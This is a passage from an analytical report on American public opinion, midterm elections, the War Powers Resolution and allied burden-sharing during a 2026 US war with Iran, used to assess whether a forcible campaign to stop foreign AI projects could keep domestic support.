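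Other polls that month were no better for Trump. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran* (2026) found that six in ten respondents thought the action had gone too far. It also found that 27% trusted Trump to make the right decisions about using force abroad, much the same as before the war. An Ipsos poll in March found that 66% wanted to end American involvement quickly, even if the country did not achieve all its goals.

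Later polls asked different questions, so they don't form a trend, but the results were similarly bad. The last row comes from the AP Voter Poll, a large survey of voters in the November elections, as reported in *After midterm loss, Trump is left to weigh his next move* (Madhani, Sanders and colleagues, 2026).

| Dates (2026) | Source | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 19–23 | AP-NORC | 1,150 adults | Military action has gone too far | 60% |
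| | | | It has been about right | 26% |
| | | | It has not gone far enough | 13% |
| May 1–3 | Smeltz and El Baz | 1,018 adults | The war is bad for the US cost of living | 86% |
| | | | It is bad for US national security | 65% |
| July 10–21 | Smeltz and El Baz | 2,156 adults | The war has not been worth the costs | 68% |
| | | | It has been worth them | 31% |
| July 23–27 | AP-NORC | 1,165 adults | The war has not been worth fighting | 64% |
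| | | | It has been worth fighting | 33% |
| November | Madhani and colleagues | over 100,000 voters | Military action was the wrong decision | about 60% |

When the Chicago Council asked in 2012 whether the Iraq war had been worth fighting, 67% said no. By then Americans had fought there for almost nine years and nearly 4,500 service members had died. A similar share, 68%, judged the Iran war the same way in under five months, after 18 American deaths. Mueller's rule that support falls as deaths mount can't account for this, because most of the opposition was there from the start.

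Partisanship explains much of the missing rally. In the March AP-NORC poll, nine in ten Democrats said that the action had gone too far. After September 11, leaders of both parties had backed a Republican president, and their voters followed. That did not happen in 2026, and Berinsky would say that voters took their cue from politicians. Republicans did not rally very strongly either, since only 52% of them called the action about right. In July, 63% of Republicans told the Chicago Council that the war had been worth the costs. The share was 77% among Republicans who identified with Trump's Make America Great Again movement and 41% among other Republicans. Trump had campaigned on staying out of foreign wars, so his most loyal supporters were following him rather than that promise.

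Trump had also done little to prepare the public, and no attack like Pearl Harbor or September 11 had come first. The threat from an AI project would be even harder to explain to people who had seen no harm from it.

Before the war, polls had long shown majorities in favor of using force to stop Iran's nuclear program. In March 2026, during the war, only about a third of respondents supported air strikes on military targets in Iran, although many others had no opinion. People answering a hypothetical question can imagine a quick, successful war, which is a reason to be wary of any future poll that shows strong support for stopping a dangerous AI project by force.

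### The bomb and the gas pump

Two results from a March AP-NORC poll are more informative than the approval ratings. 65% of Americans said preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon was an extremely or very important foreign policy goal, and 67% said the same about preventing US oil and gas prices from rising. The difference is within the poll's four-point margin of error.

Pollsters did not ask respondents to choose between preventing an Iranian bomb and keeping gas prices low, and a person can want both. But the war put these goals in conflict. Voters who still cared about preventing a bomb could turn against the war if they cared as much about the price of gas.

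In July, seven in ten Americans still called holding down fuel prices important, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. A majority still considered it important to stop an Iranian bomb, but Republicans stressed this more than Democrats did. The parties had also divided over how dangerous Iran's nuclear program was. The Chicago Council found in July that 49% of Americans considered the program a critical threat, the same share as in 2023. The figure was 68% among Republicans and 35% among Democrats, down from 65% of Democrats in 2010. Smeltz and El Baz suspect that the lower figures among Democrats and independents reflect opposition to the war more than a belief that it had worked. If so, a president who uses force against a danger can make half the country take it less seriously.

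Many people also doubted that force would solve the problem. In a Washington Post–Ipsos poll, 31% were confident that the war would stop Iran's nuclear development, and 66% were not. The calculation from the start, in which the United States acts when *p × B > c*, leaves out this doubt. If *q* is the chance that force removes the danger, the condition becomes *p × q × B > c*. In the invented example, the American share of the harm was 400 and the cost of acting alone was 150, so a public certain of the danger would act. If that public gives force a one-in-three chance of working, the expected gain falls to 133, which is less than the cost. Voters would have to be convinced that force would work, as well as that a foreign AI project is dangerous.

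The polling fits Gelpi's view that support depends on expected success fairly well. In May, 55% of Americans agreed that the administration had done enough to destroy Iran's military assets, but only 36% thought the United States had the advantage, and 45% saw a stalemate. By summer, 80% expected the war to go on for an extended period and 16% expected it to end within weeks, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Smeltz and El Baz cite.

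The public wanted out of the war, but not on Iran's terms. In the July Chicago Council survey, 70% could accept Iranian oil exports as part of a deal, but 74% found it unacceptable for Iran to keep its enriched uranium and 68% for it to control the strait. Six in ten rejected paying for damage to civilian infrastructure. In an AP-NORC poll taken days later, 23% favored continuing military action, 23% favored stopping it, 30% favored a pause and a negotiated ceasefire, and 24% had no opinion. With opinion divided this way, a president can't please most people by fighting on or by signing the kind of deal that would end the fighting. The easiest course is to do neither, which is close to what happened after July.

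### The November election

On November 3, Republicans lost the House and the Senate. Democrats won at least 258 House seats, the largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." Trump first blamed his party's candidates and pointed out that he had not been on the ballot. The next day he called Vance's explanation "largely true because it drove gasoline up a little bit", but added that he would do it again.

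Both men had a stake in how they explained the problem. Vance may run for president in 2028, and he had been among the most skeptical people in the White House before the war, so blaming the war made him look farsighted. Trump reduced the problem to fuel prices, which let him defend the decision to go to war.

The president's party has lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterm elections since 1946 (Shoaib, 2026, *Where Trump's huge midterms defeat ranks among worst in history*).

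| | House seats lost by the president's party | Senate seats lost |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 1946 | about 26 | about 4 |
| 2018, Trump's first midterm | 41 | none (gained 2) |
| 2026 | at least 41 | at least 7 |

The 2026 House figure compares the 218 seats Republicans held before the election with the seats they held after it, which number at most 177 because Democrats won 258. The Senate figure is from the day after the vote, when two races were still open.

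Republicans did clearly worse than usual, but they would also have lost the House in an ordinary midterm, and might well have lost the Senate. They held 53 Senate seats, Democrats needed a net gain of four to take control, and four is the average loss. So the war was at most partly responsible for the losses beyond the average, about 15 House seats and three Senate seats. Even that is a generous estimate, since Trump's party lost as many House seats in 2018 without a war of this kind. The Senate result is harder to dismiss, because five of the seven seats Republicans lost were in states that Trump had won by double digits in 2024. But different states vote for senators each time, and Republicans had 22 seats to defend this year against the Democrats' 13.

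Voters also said the war mattered less to them than the economy. In the AP Voter Poll, about a third called the war "crucial" to how they voted for Congress, while roughly half said the same of the cost of living or of government corruption. *Iran conflict was 'crucial' factor in Republican rout* (MacKinnon, 2026) cites NBC's exit poll, in which 34% called the war crucial, 40% a major factor and 19% a minor one. It adds these together to report that the war affected 93% of voters, which makes the war sound decisive even for those who called it a minor factor. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that economic issues concerned voters most in NBC's polling.

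Many of the voters who called the war crucial must have been Democrats who would never have voted Republican. Nearly everyone who voted for a Democrat for the House thought going to war had been wrong, and about eight in ten of those who voted for a Republican thought it had been right. An exit poll can't show how many people changed their vote, or turned out at all, because of the war.

But voters who named the cost of living may have had the war in mind. In May, 86% said the war was bad for the cost of living, including 76% of Republicans. Josh Turek, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Iowa, described voters who struggled to pay for food and electricity and then, because of the war, for gas as well. The restaurant server in Bethlehem, who had sat out the 2024 election and was now eager to vote for any Democrat, talked about prices and pay. A pollster could reasonably have recorded him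 as either an economic or an antiwar voter.

Vance probably overstated the case, and Trump's explanation fit the evidence better than his "a little bit" suggested. The war made a bad year for Republicans worse, mostly by raising prices.

### What the election changed

A month after the vote, the war was still going on. Ravid (2026) judged in *After midterm defeat, Trump faces mostly bad options in Iran* that there was no tidy way to "finish the job". Brian Haggerty, a former CIA analyst quoted by Madhani and colleagues, suspected that Trump might even feel less restrained now that the political damage was done. The new Congress would not sit until January.

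The election may have mattered more before it took place than after. For weeks Trump had threatened to resume full-scale bombing after November 3 if Iran did not settle. Officials in the Middle East said his administration was signaling that Iran's leverage would shrink after the vote. In effect, the administration was telling Iran that voters were holding the president back, but only until the election. Iran could have worked this out from the election date without being told. A government with a forbidden AI project could also plan around American elections, working fastest in the months when a president least wanted higher prices or new casualties.

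### Allies, cost or length?

The Iran case can't show whether Americans turned against the war because they were fighting it without most of their allies. The war was also long, expensive for drivers, confused in its aims and led by a president whom most Americans did not trust with military force. All of these were present together, so their effects can't be separated.

Israel was America's main partner in both Iran campaigns, and European allies stayed out of the American strikes both times, so their absence can't explain why the first campaign did so little political damage and the second became an election issue. Length and fuel prices are much more likely explanations. But most Americans disapproved of the first campaign too, when it had lasted one night and cost them almost nothing, so some of the opposition must have other causes. Distrust of Trump is an obvious one, and the absence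 of European allies could be another.

Polls from March found that majorities already opposed the war within its first month, so its later length can't have caused that opposition. But people were already worried about fuel prices and may have expected the war to last longer than "weeks".

Only a few of the survey questions concerned allies. In May, 63% of Americans told the Chicago Council that the administration had not done enough to consult key allies and partners in the region, and 72% thought that the war had hurt relations with allies. These answers suggest that people noticed the strain with allies, but they don't show that anyone would have supported the war if more countries had joined it. The consultation question was also limited to allies and partners in the Middle East, whereas the governments that Trump berated over Hormuz were European. And the answers split by party, as they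 did on everything else. At least eight in ten Democrats said there had been too little consultation, while two-thirds or more of Republicans said there had been enough. Many of those Democrats would presumably have opposed the war even if every NATO navy had sent ships to the strait.

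## What Congress can stop: the War Powers Resolution from 1973 to 2026

By the summer of 2026 most Americans opposed the war with Iran, which Congress had never authorized. In June, during a truce, both chambers voted to end the war, but in July the truce collapsed and American attacks resumed. An effort to restrain AI by force could also lose majority support and still go on, so it matters how much opposition in Congress is needed to stop a president who wants to continue.

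### The 60-day clock

The Constitution lets Congress declare war and control spending, and makes the president commander in chief. It doesn't settle who decides on the many conflicts that nobody declares. In November 1973, after years of undeclared war in Vietnam and a secret bombing campaign in Cambodia, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto. This law requires reports to Congress on hostilities and limits how long they may last without its approval. It works in steps:

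1. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a place where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours.
2. A 60-day clock starts when the president submits the report or when it was due, whichever comes first.
3. After 60 days the president must stop, unless Congress has declared war, passed a specific authorization or extended the deadline. (There is also an exception if an attack on the United States prevents Congress from meeting.)
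4. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

Under this design, Congress doesn't have to act to end a war. If it does nothing, the operation becomes unlawful when the time limit expires.

Congress can also order an earlier end in two ways. The 1973 law provided for a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which does not go to the president. The other way is a joint resolution, which becomes law if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. Congress gave these joint resolutions a fast track in 1983, so senators who want to end a war can force a vote on one, and a simple majority can pass it.

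### What an immigration case did to the law

Congress added the fast track because the Supreme Court, in an immigration case, had just cast doubt on the concurrent route. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension by its own vote, and the House canceled Chadha's. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court ruled this one-chamber veto unconstitutional because a measure that changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature must pass both chambers and then be presented to the president. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but is not presented to the president. Justice Byron White, who dissented, listed the War Powers Resolution among the laws that the ruling endangered.

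Some lawyers think Congress can still use a concurrent resolution to end a war. In Chadha's case, they argue, Congress had delegated a power to the executive and was trying to take back one use of it. But the president never had the power to start a war, they say, so a president who fights without authorization isn't using a power that Congress delegated. The argument is reasonable, but no court has accepted it, and presidents don't accept it either.

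Congress wrote the War Powers Resolution so that a war could not continue without majority support. But if a joint resolution is the only binding way to stop a war, opponents need 67 senators and 290 House members to override a veto when everyone votes. The president could then keep fighting with the support of 34 senators or 146 House members, about a third of one chamber.

### How presidents have read the law

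Presidents of both parties have doubted that the 60-day limit is constitutional, but they have usually argued that it didn't apply rather than openly defy it. The law does not define "hostilities", and President Barack Obama's lawyers relied on this in 2011 to make that argument.

Obama reported the air campaign in Libya to Congress on March 21, 2011, so the 60-day limit ran out on May 20. The campaign continued until October. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that American forces were not in "hostilities" under the 1973 law. He argued that NATO was leading a limited mission in which the Americans mostly refueled aircraft and supplied intelligence, with occasional strikes. He added that no Americans had died, none were exchanging fire with Libyan troops, and the conflict was unlikely to escalate. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly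 disagreed, but Obama sided with Koh.

On June 24 the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the Libya campaign. But the same day it voted 238 to 180 against cutting off most of the campaign's funding, so members avoided responsibility both for the war and for ending it.

Koh's argument depended partly on allies flying most of the strike missions, so it would be harder to make if the United States were enforcing AI restraint alone. A president could still use much of it to defend cyberattacks on a foreign AI project or drone strikes in a weak country. It would not cover missile strikes on data centers in China, because the risk of escalation would be obvious. A single night of bombing, like the one in Iran in June 2025, would end well before the resolution's 60-day limit, and a president could order such a strike every year.

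Congress has twice passed a joint resolution to limit military action, and President Donald Trump vetoed both. In 2019 Congress directed him to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, by 54 votes to 46 in the Senate and 247 to 175 in the House. The Senate's attempt to override the veto failed with 53 votes in favor. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases used by American troops in Iraq. Congress then passed the second resolution, against further hostilities with Iran, by 55 to 45 in the Senate and 227 to 186 in the House. The attempt to override that veto failed with 49 votes in favor.

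In 2026 the administration found another way around the deadline. The war began on February 28, so the 48-hour report was due by March 2 and the 60 days ended on May 1. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports the White House's position that the April ceasefire had ended the hostilities, so Congress had nothing to stop. But the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports during the ceasefire, and governments have traditionally treated a blockade as an act of war.

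CNBC's *Congress splits on war powers resolutions* (2026) reported on July 23 that Trump had told Congress he had restarted the war. If the ceasefire did end the first war, the second should have had its own 60-day limit, which would have run out by September 21 at the latest. The two countries were still exchanging strikes in December. If every pause cancels the old 60-day count and every new attack starts another, a president can fight for years without reaching day 60. The White House also maintains that the law is unconstitutional, so its case doesn't depend on the ceasefire argument.

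Judges have kept out of these disputes. In 1999 Representative Tom Campbell and other House members sued President Bill Clinton over the bombing of Yugoslavia, which lasted 78 days without specific authorization. An appeals court dismissed the case because the members lacked standing, the right to bring it. Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution told Zengerle that it was also unclear who could sue over Iran.

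### The Iran votes

These are the main votes on ending hostilities with Iran since the one-night strikes of June 2025.

| Date | Chamber | Measure | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2025 | Senate | Joint resolution, days after the strikes | 47–53 |
| Early June 2026 | House | Concurrent resolution | 215–208 |
| June 23, 2026 | Senate | The same concurrent resolution | 50–48 |
| July 23, 2026 | House | A second resolution | 214–208 |
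| July 23, 2026 | Senate | Joint resolution | 47–49 |
| September 24, 2026 | Senate | The House's July resolution | 49–50 |

The June concurrent resolution, sponsored by Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, was the first of its kind to pass both chambers since 1973. Zengerle reported for Reuters that it was the first time both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities, but they had already done so in the joint resolutions of 2019 and 2020. Unlike those, this one was not subject to a veto. Trump called it "poorly timed and meaningless", and a White House official pointed out that it had no force of law.

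The resolution's majority was also fragile. Four of the 53 Republican senators supported it and two were absent, one in the hospital and the other traveling with Trump for part of the day, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). If both had voted no, the resolution would have failed on a 50–50 tie. Roll Call called the vote arguably the clearest signal yet of bipartisan opposition to the war, but few Senate Republicans supported the resolution.

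Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, one of the four, changed course within a day. He got into a shouting match with Trump over the resolution at a lunch for Republican senators. Vice President JD Vance and the envoy Steve Witkoff later briefed him on Iran. That night he helped block a separate war powers resolution, Pecorin (2026) reported in *In reversal, Senate votes to block war powers resolution*. Cassidy had already lost his primary, a defeat Trump had helped bring about, so fear of the next election can't easily explain the switch.

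The June vote was also relatively easy because a truce was in force and senators were mostly telling Trump not to break it. By July 23 the fighting had resumed and Americans had been killed. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, argued that forcing Trump to withdraw during a war would badly damage American credibility. The Senate measure got three fewer votes than in June. Absences affected all these counts, so the drop may mean little, but Congress might find it easier to forbid a war during a pause than to end one while troops are dying.

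In September one more Republican, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, joined the war's critics. He was not running again. DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, notes that a Democrat who probably would have voted yes was absent. Her vote would have tied the count, and Vance could have broken the tie, as he had on a resolution about Venezuela.

Trump called the four House Republicans who voted for the June resolution "GRANDSTANDERS!" and said they should be ashamed. Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported that many Republicans had private doubts about how the administration was handling the war but knew that voting against it could hurt them.

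Voters may have been more willing than members of Congress to end the war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in November, 71% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, wanted Congress to pass legislation ending it. Most Republican voters still defended the decision to go to war, so many of them presumably thought that starting it was right but that Congress should now end it.

### Refusing to pay

Congress has more power over money. A president can veto a law against spending on a war, but he needs spending bills to run the government and can't veto Congress's refusal to pass one. Congress can therefore attach a ban on spending for the war to one of those bills.

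Congress cut off funding for Nixon's bombing of Cambodia in 1973, a few months before it passed the War Powers Resolution. The last American combat troops had left Vietnam in March, but the bombing of Cambodia continued. In June Congress passed a spending bill that banned money for the bombing. Nixon vetoed it, and the House fell 35 votes short of overriding him. Members then threatened to attach the ban to other bills, including the one that would keep the government running after June 30. Nixon agreed to a compromise that ended funding for American combat in or over Cambodia, Laos and North and South Vietnam on August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

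The 1973 funding cutoff is the best evidence that Congress can stop a war against a president's wishes. But Nixon was badly weakened by Watergate, and he still got six more weeks of bombing. Congress also acted very late. In January 1971 it had repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which presidents had used since 1964 as authority for the war, and the fighting went on for two more years. Nearly all of the 58,000 Americans killed in the war had died by the time Congress cut off the money.

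Congress had less effect in later cases. After eighteen Americans died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, Congress cut off money for combat operations in Somalia after March 31, 1994, but Clinton had already chosen that date for the withdrawal. Democrats won both chambers in November 2006, largely because of Iraq. President George W. Bush then ordered more troops there, and the following spring Democrats passed a war funding bill with a timetable for withdrawal. Bush vetoed it, the House could not override him, and by the end of May Congress had approved the money without the timetable. Members feared that voters would accuse them of abandoning troops in the field.

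### The December 11 deadline

Congress was trying again in early December 2026. Government funding was due to run out on December 11, and Senate Republicans needed Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to pass a new funding bill. The Democratic senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley wanted the bill to include a ban on Pentagon spending for the use of force against Iran until Congress authorized it. The announcement from Merkley's office, *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026), listed four exceptions: defense against attack, intelligence work, non-operational support for allies and the evacuation of Americans. The ban would cover the naval blockade of Iran. In exchange, Democrats offered some of the money the administration wanted to replace munitions.

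Several Republicans were interested, which would have seemed unlikely in June. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he would "like to think" a compromise was possible (Rainey, 2026, *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War*). Josh Hawley of Missouri said that the proposal seemed "pretty sensible" and that he did not support offensive action in Iran (Cappelletti and Jalonick, 2026, *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran*). But Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, refused to back anything that Trump opposed.

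The disagreement was mostly about the blockade. Republicans seemed willing to limit offensive operations but would not accept interference with the blockade, according to *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026). In June, the United States and Iran had lifted their blockades together. A law that stopped the bombing but left the American blockade in place might therefore do little to reopen the Strait of Hormuz or lower fuel prices.

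The word "offensive" is a problem too. Trump has repeatedly described the war as defensive, and the administration has applied that label to most American operations against Iran. The amendment would require the administration to notify Congress of defensive operations within three days, which would expose misuse of the label but not prevent it. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, thought the restrictions were worth accepting to avoid a shutdown, partly because "Presidents have a lot of loopholes" (Reuters, *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding government shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*, 2026). The restrictions are weak if members vote for them because they expect the president to get around them.

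Democrats also disagreed about how far to push. Duckworth said she would vote against any temporary funding deal without her restrictions. Three other senators had joined her in a similar pledge in November (Quigley, 2026, *Democrats mulling Iran war funding cutoff strategy*). But Chris Coons of Delaware told reporters that his Democratic colleagues all agreed they did not need to shut down the government. Rosa DeLauro, who was expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January, objected that a shutdown "does not end the war". She was right about that, since troops keep working through a shutdown even if their pay is late.

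Coons's remark weakened the threat, but Democrats still had leverage because Republicans wanted the munitions money. Negotiators hoped to have a text by the weekend of December 5. Any deal would need Trump's signature.

### The Congress that meets in January

Democrats will control both chambers of the Congress due to be sworn in on January 3, 2027. With at least 258 House seats and at least 54 Senate seats, they will be able to pass war powers resolutions almost at will. If Trump vetoes a joint resolution, they will need 32 House Republicans and as many as 13 Senate Republicans to override him. They will need one more Senate Republican if John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, the only Democrat to vote against the Senate measures in June, July and September, keeps opposing such measures. In June 2026, four Republicans in each chamber voted to end the war.

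The House and Senate could also pass a new concurrent resolution and sue as institutions to enforce it. That would remove one objection to earlier lawsuits, that they came from individual members who couldn't persuade their colleagues. Judges might still decline to hear the case, and the war could easily end before they ruled.

Money is the more promising tool. The president has asked Congress to raise the defense budget from about $950 billion to $1.5 trillion and to add $67 billion for the war. Democrats can refuse these increases without Republican votes. The Jerusalem Post's *Can a new Congress end the United States' war with Iran?*, a Reuters explainer, adds that they could put bans on war spending in the regular budget bills, though those bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoed them to keep the war going, he would risk a shutdown and the troops' pay. The new majority could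 also leave the war out of the annual defense policy bill.

But refusing money works slowly. By November the administration had been waging the war for eight months without the $67 billion. The military already had the bombs, ships and aircraft, and a president can use them and ask Congress to pay for replacements later.

Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. They may also try again to impeach Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, after an attempt led by the Republican Thomas Massie failed in November. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but removing Hegseth would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. These steps would keep the war in the news but would not directly stop it.

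### Can Congress stop a determined president?

The record suggests that Congress can't stop a determined president with a war powers resolution. In more than fifty years, it has never used the 1973 law to force a president to end a military operation. Trump vetoed two joint resolutions and ignored a concurrent one. Congress can stop a president by cutting off money, as it did with Nixon, but that took several years and a weak president.

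Some political scientists think this test is too strict. Congress may influence wars without winning a vote, because hearings, critical speeches and close votes make a war politically harder for the president. In *While Dangers Gather* (2007), William Howell and Jon Pevehouse studied thousands of foreign crises between 1945 and 2000 in which a president might have used force. Presidents were less likely to respond with a major operation, and slower to do so, when the opposing party held more seats in Congress. The pattern was weak or absent for small operations. Douglas Kriner found in *After the Rubicon* (2010) that wars already under way tended to be shorter when the president's party was weaker in Congress, and when members held critical hearings or voted to limit the war.

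Lebanon is one of Kriner's main cases. In October 1983 Congress authorized American marines to stay in Beirut for eighteen months. Less than two weeks later a truck bomb killed 241 American service members there. Members of both parties grew more critical over the winter. In February 1984 President Ronald Reagan announced that he was pulling the marines out, although no law required him to and the authorization had more than a year left.

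Kriner's evidence on hearings and votes is open to the objection that Congress is most likely to investigate wars that are going badly, which presidents are most likely to leave anyway. The number of seats each party holds is better evidence, because an election has usually settled it before the war starts. But a president whose party holds more seats may take on more ambitious wars, which would last longer regardless.

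The Iran war fits Howell and Pevehouse's finding, since Republicans held both chambers when Trump began a very large operation. Kriner's finding is harder to test so far. Fighting resumed in July despite the June vote. That month Speaker Mike Johnson urged Trump to "wrap it up" in Iran, and the two countries soon paused their attacks, but fuel prices and American deaths were also adding pressure to stop. Yemen supports Kriner's finding slightly better. In November 2018, as opposition grew in the Senate, the United States stopped refueling Saudi warplanes, months before Congress passed the resolution that Trump vetoed.

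Open opposition in Congress can also influence the enemy. Trump complained that senators who voted for the June resolution were giving "comfort" to Iran and making his job harder. He had an interest in saying so, but Kriner also thinks that adversaries watch Congress. In his account, an enemy keeps fighting if it expects the Americans to leave, which raises the war's toll and gives the president another reason to end it. But that enemy may also refuse terms it would otherwise have accepted. If Iran expects the new Congress to cut off funding, it has good reason to hold out until January, and the war will last longer than if Congress had stayed quiet.

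January will test Kriner's theory more directly, because the president's party will suddenly be much weaker while the war continues. The nearest precedent is not encouraging, since American troops stayed in Iraq for almost five years after the Democrats took over Congress in 2007.

### Permission that is hard to withdraw

A campaign of force against AI projects abroad could last much longer than any of these wars, since MIRI's proposed halt might last decades. In that time, midterm elections would repeatedly produce hostile Congresses. They probably could not order the campaign to stop, but it would need them to approve its budget.

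A president could make the campaign much safer from Congress by getting an authorization for use of military force at the start. The 60-day clock would then no longer apply, and opponents would have to pass a repeal, which the president could veto. One vote taken in a moment of alarm could therefore permit enforcement long after the alarm had faded. Congress did not repeal its 2002 authorization for the Iraq war until December 2025. The 2001 authorization against those responsible for September 11 is still in force.

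## Polls and experiments on acting without allies

The Iran war can't show how much support a campaign loses when allies stay out, because too much else went wrong in it. Political scientists avoid this problem with survey experiments. They describe an imaginary crisis, change one fact, and randomly assign which version each respondent reads. If the groups are large, they will be alike in party, age and nearly everything else, so any sizable difference between their answers must come from the changed fact.

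Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf. Participants read a story about an attack on an unnamed country. The researchers varied four facts in the story, including whether the victim was an ally of the participant's own country. Each fact had two possible values, so there were sixteen versions. Researchers can measure the effect of an alliance by comparing everyone who read about an ally with everyone who did not, because both groups get the same mixture of the other three facts.

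### Cost, advice and fairness

Partners might raise support for a campaign by sharing its expense and casualties. Their agreement might also persuade people that the campaign is wise. Or people might think it unfair to pay for something that others enjoy for free, and be more willing to pay when everyone does.

If Americans mainly want to save money, Washington should ask its allies for money, as it did in 1990. If they want reassurance, a public endorsement from allies might help as much as money. If they want fairness, an allied contribution would help even if it saved the United States nothing.

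An experiment could separate the effect of fairness from the effects of American cost and allied approval. Researchers would tell all respondents that a campaign will cost the United States $10 billion a year and that allied governments approve of it. They would then tell half the respondents that the allies are also paying $10 billion, and the other half that the allies are paying nothing. Because the American cost and the allies' approval are the same in both versions, a difference in support would mostly reflect fairness, though people might also take a payment as proof that the allies' approval is sincere. The best-known experiments instead vary an endorsement, a treaty or a tax.

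### A second opinion on the president

Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, analyzed survey data and ran an experiment on a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. In the experiment, an international institution's endorsement raised support among people who valued that institution and among people who lacked confidence in the president. The endorsement mattered less to people who trusted the president.

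This is fairly good evidence that partners matter as advisers, because an endorsement brings no money or troops. If people wanted partners only for money and troops, it is hard to see why their trust in the president would matter. But respondents may have assumed that an institution that endorsed the intervention would also help with it, and that expected help could explain part of the effect.

In *Unpacking the Cues*, Grieco, Matsumura and Tago later tested UN and NATO backing separately, using a hypothetical Trump administration proposal for a safe zone in Syria. Confidence in Trump again seemed to affect how people responded. If that holds generally, an endorsement helps most when few people trust the president. Few people trusted Trump when he attacked Iran, and he did little to seek an endorsement.

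A president who wanted to attack a foreign AI project might need a second opinion even more, since voters could not inspect the project themselves. Allied intelligence services that had independently reached the same conclusion could help persuade voters, even if their governments took no part in the attack.

### Fairness can also make Americans pay

*Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks, 2021) varied whether the victim of an attack had an alliance with the United States. An alliance greatly increased Americans' willingness to intervene. It made them worry more about their country's reputation if it stayed out and feel a moral obligation to help, out of loyalty and fairness. The effect was largest when intervening was expensive and the United States had little at stake.

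One would expect the opposite from a public that resents paying for others. Americans seem to think breaking a promise is also unfair, so a sense of fairness can keep them paying for an ally that contributes little.

The result isn't limited to Americans. *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support for war* reports an experiment by Tomz, Weeks and Kirk Bansak on 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries. The voters read a scenario in which Russia had attacked another country, and were far more willing to defend that country if it was described as a NATO member. Smetana and his colleagues found the effect outside NATO as well, though it was comparatively weaker there, according to Charles University's summary of their experiment.

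These experiments are about defending a victim, whereas a campaign to restrain AI would mean attacking a violator. If the results carry over at all, they suggest a treaty that required its members to act would get more public support than one that merely allowed them to. MIRI's draft agreement allows most enforcement but doesn't require it, so a president could not tell voters that the United States had promised to strike.

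### The bill voters notice

In *Borrowing Support for War* (2017), Flores-Macías and Kreps ran experiments in the United States and Britain that varied how the government would pay for a war. According to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, support was around 15% lower when the war was funded by taxes instead of borrowing. The drop was similar in both countries and across parties and types of war.

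That figure appears to mean 15% of the original support, not 15 percentage points. In one scenario, a tax lowered American support from 51.7% to 43.6%, according to a Daily Kos post about the study. The eight-point loss is small but enough to turn a majority into a minority. The post also reports a follow-up in which a tax reduced support by 12% and casualties reduced it by 20%.

Later experiments found that broad taxes that weigh most on people with low incomes reduced support for war, while taxes on the wealthy did not. A rise in fuel prices is a lot like a broad tax, which may help explain why the Iran war was so unpopular even though the Pentagon's bill was modest.

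*How Are America's Wars Financed?* summarizes Kreps's argument that presidents since the Second World War have borrowed for limited wars to avoid angering the public. If so, an allied payment that only reduces the deficit may do little for public support, because voters who didn't notice the borrowing won't notice a reduction in it. Allies would help more by easing burdens that voters can see, such as by taking on dangerous missions or relieving fuel shortages.

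### What Americans do about uncooperative allies

The Loop's *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate* describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans, in which an ally's policies conflicted with American interests. Respondents strongly supported punishing the ally, especially with economic sanctions or cuts in military aid. They also wanted the United States to contribute less to the alliance. Their answers varied a good deal with the type of disagreement and how the ally was governed.

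The author argues that a president's threats are only as credible as the public support behind them. This bears on Olson and Zeckhauser's doubt about the largest ally's threats, because Americans apparently would support carrying out some of them. But voters give up nothing by approving of sanctions in a survey, and the allies in the experiment were disobedient rather than stingy.

Polls address stinginess more directly, but they lack a comparison group. In June 2024, Military Times' *Americans want more intervention in foreign affairs* reported growing reluctance to give military aid to governments that fail to "do their fair share". The poll came from the Reagan Institute, which promotes American leadership abroad.

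The same institute tested five arguments for staying committed to NATO in its *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026). The least persuasive was that members had recently raised their defense spending because the United States insisted. It made 60% of respondents more likely to support staying, compared with 64% to 66% for the other four. Its figure was no higher than 60% even among people who wanted to leave the alliance. If unfair burdens were Americans' main objection to NATO, this argument should have been the most persuasive.

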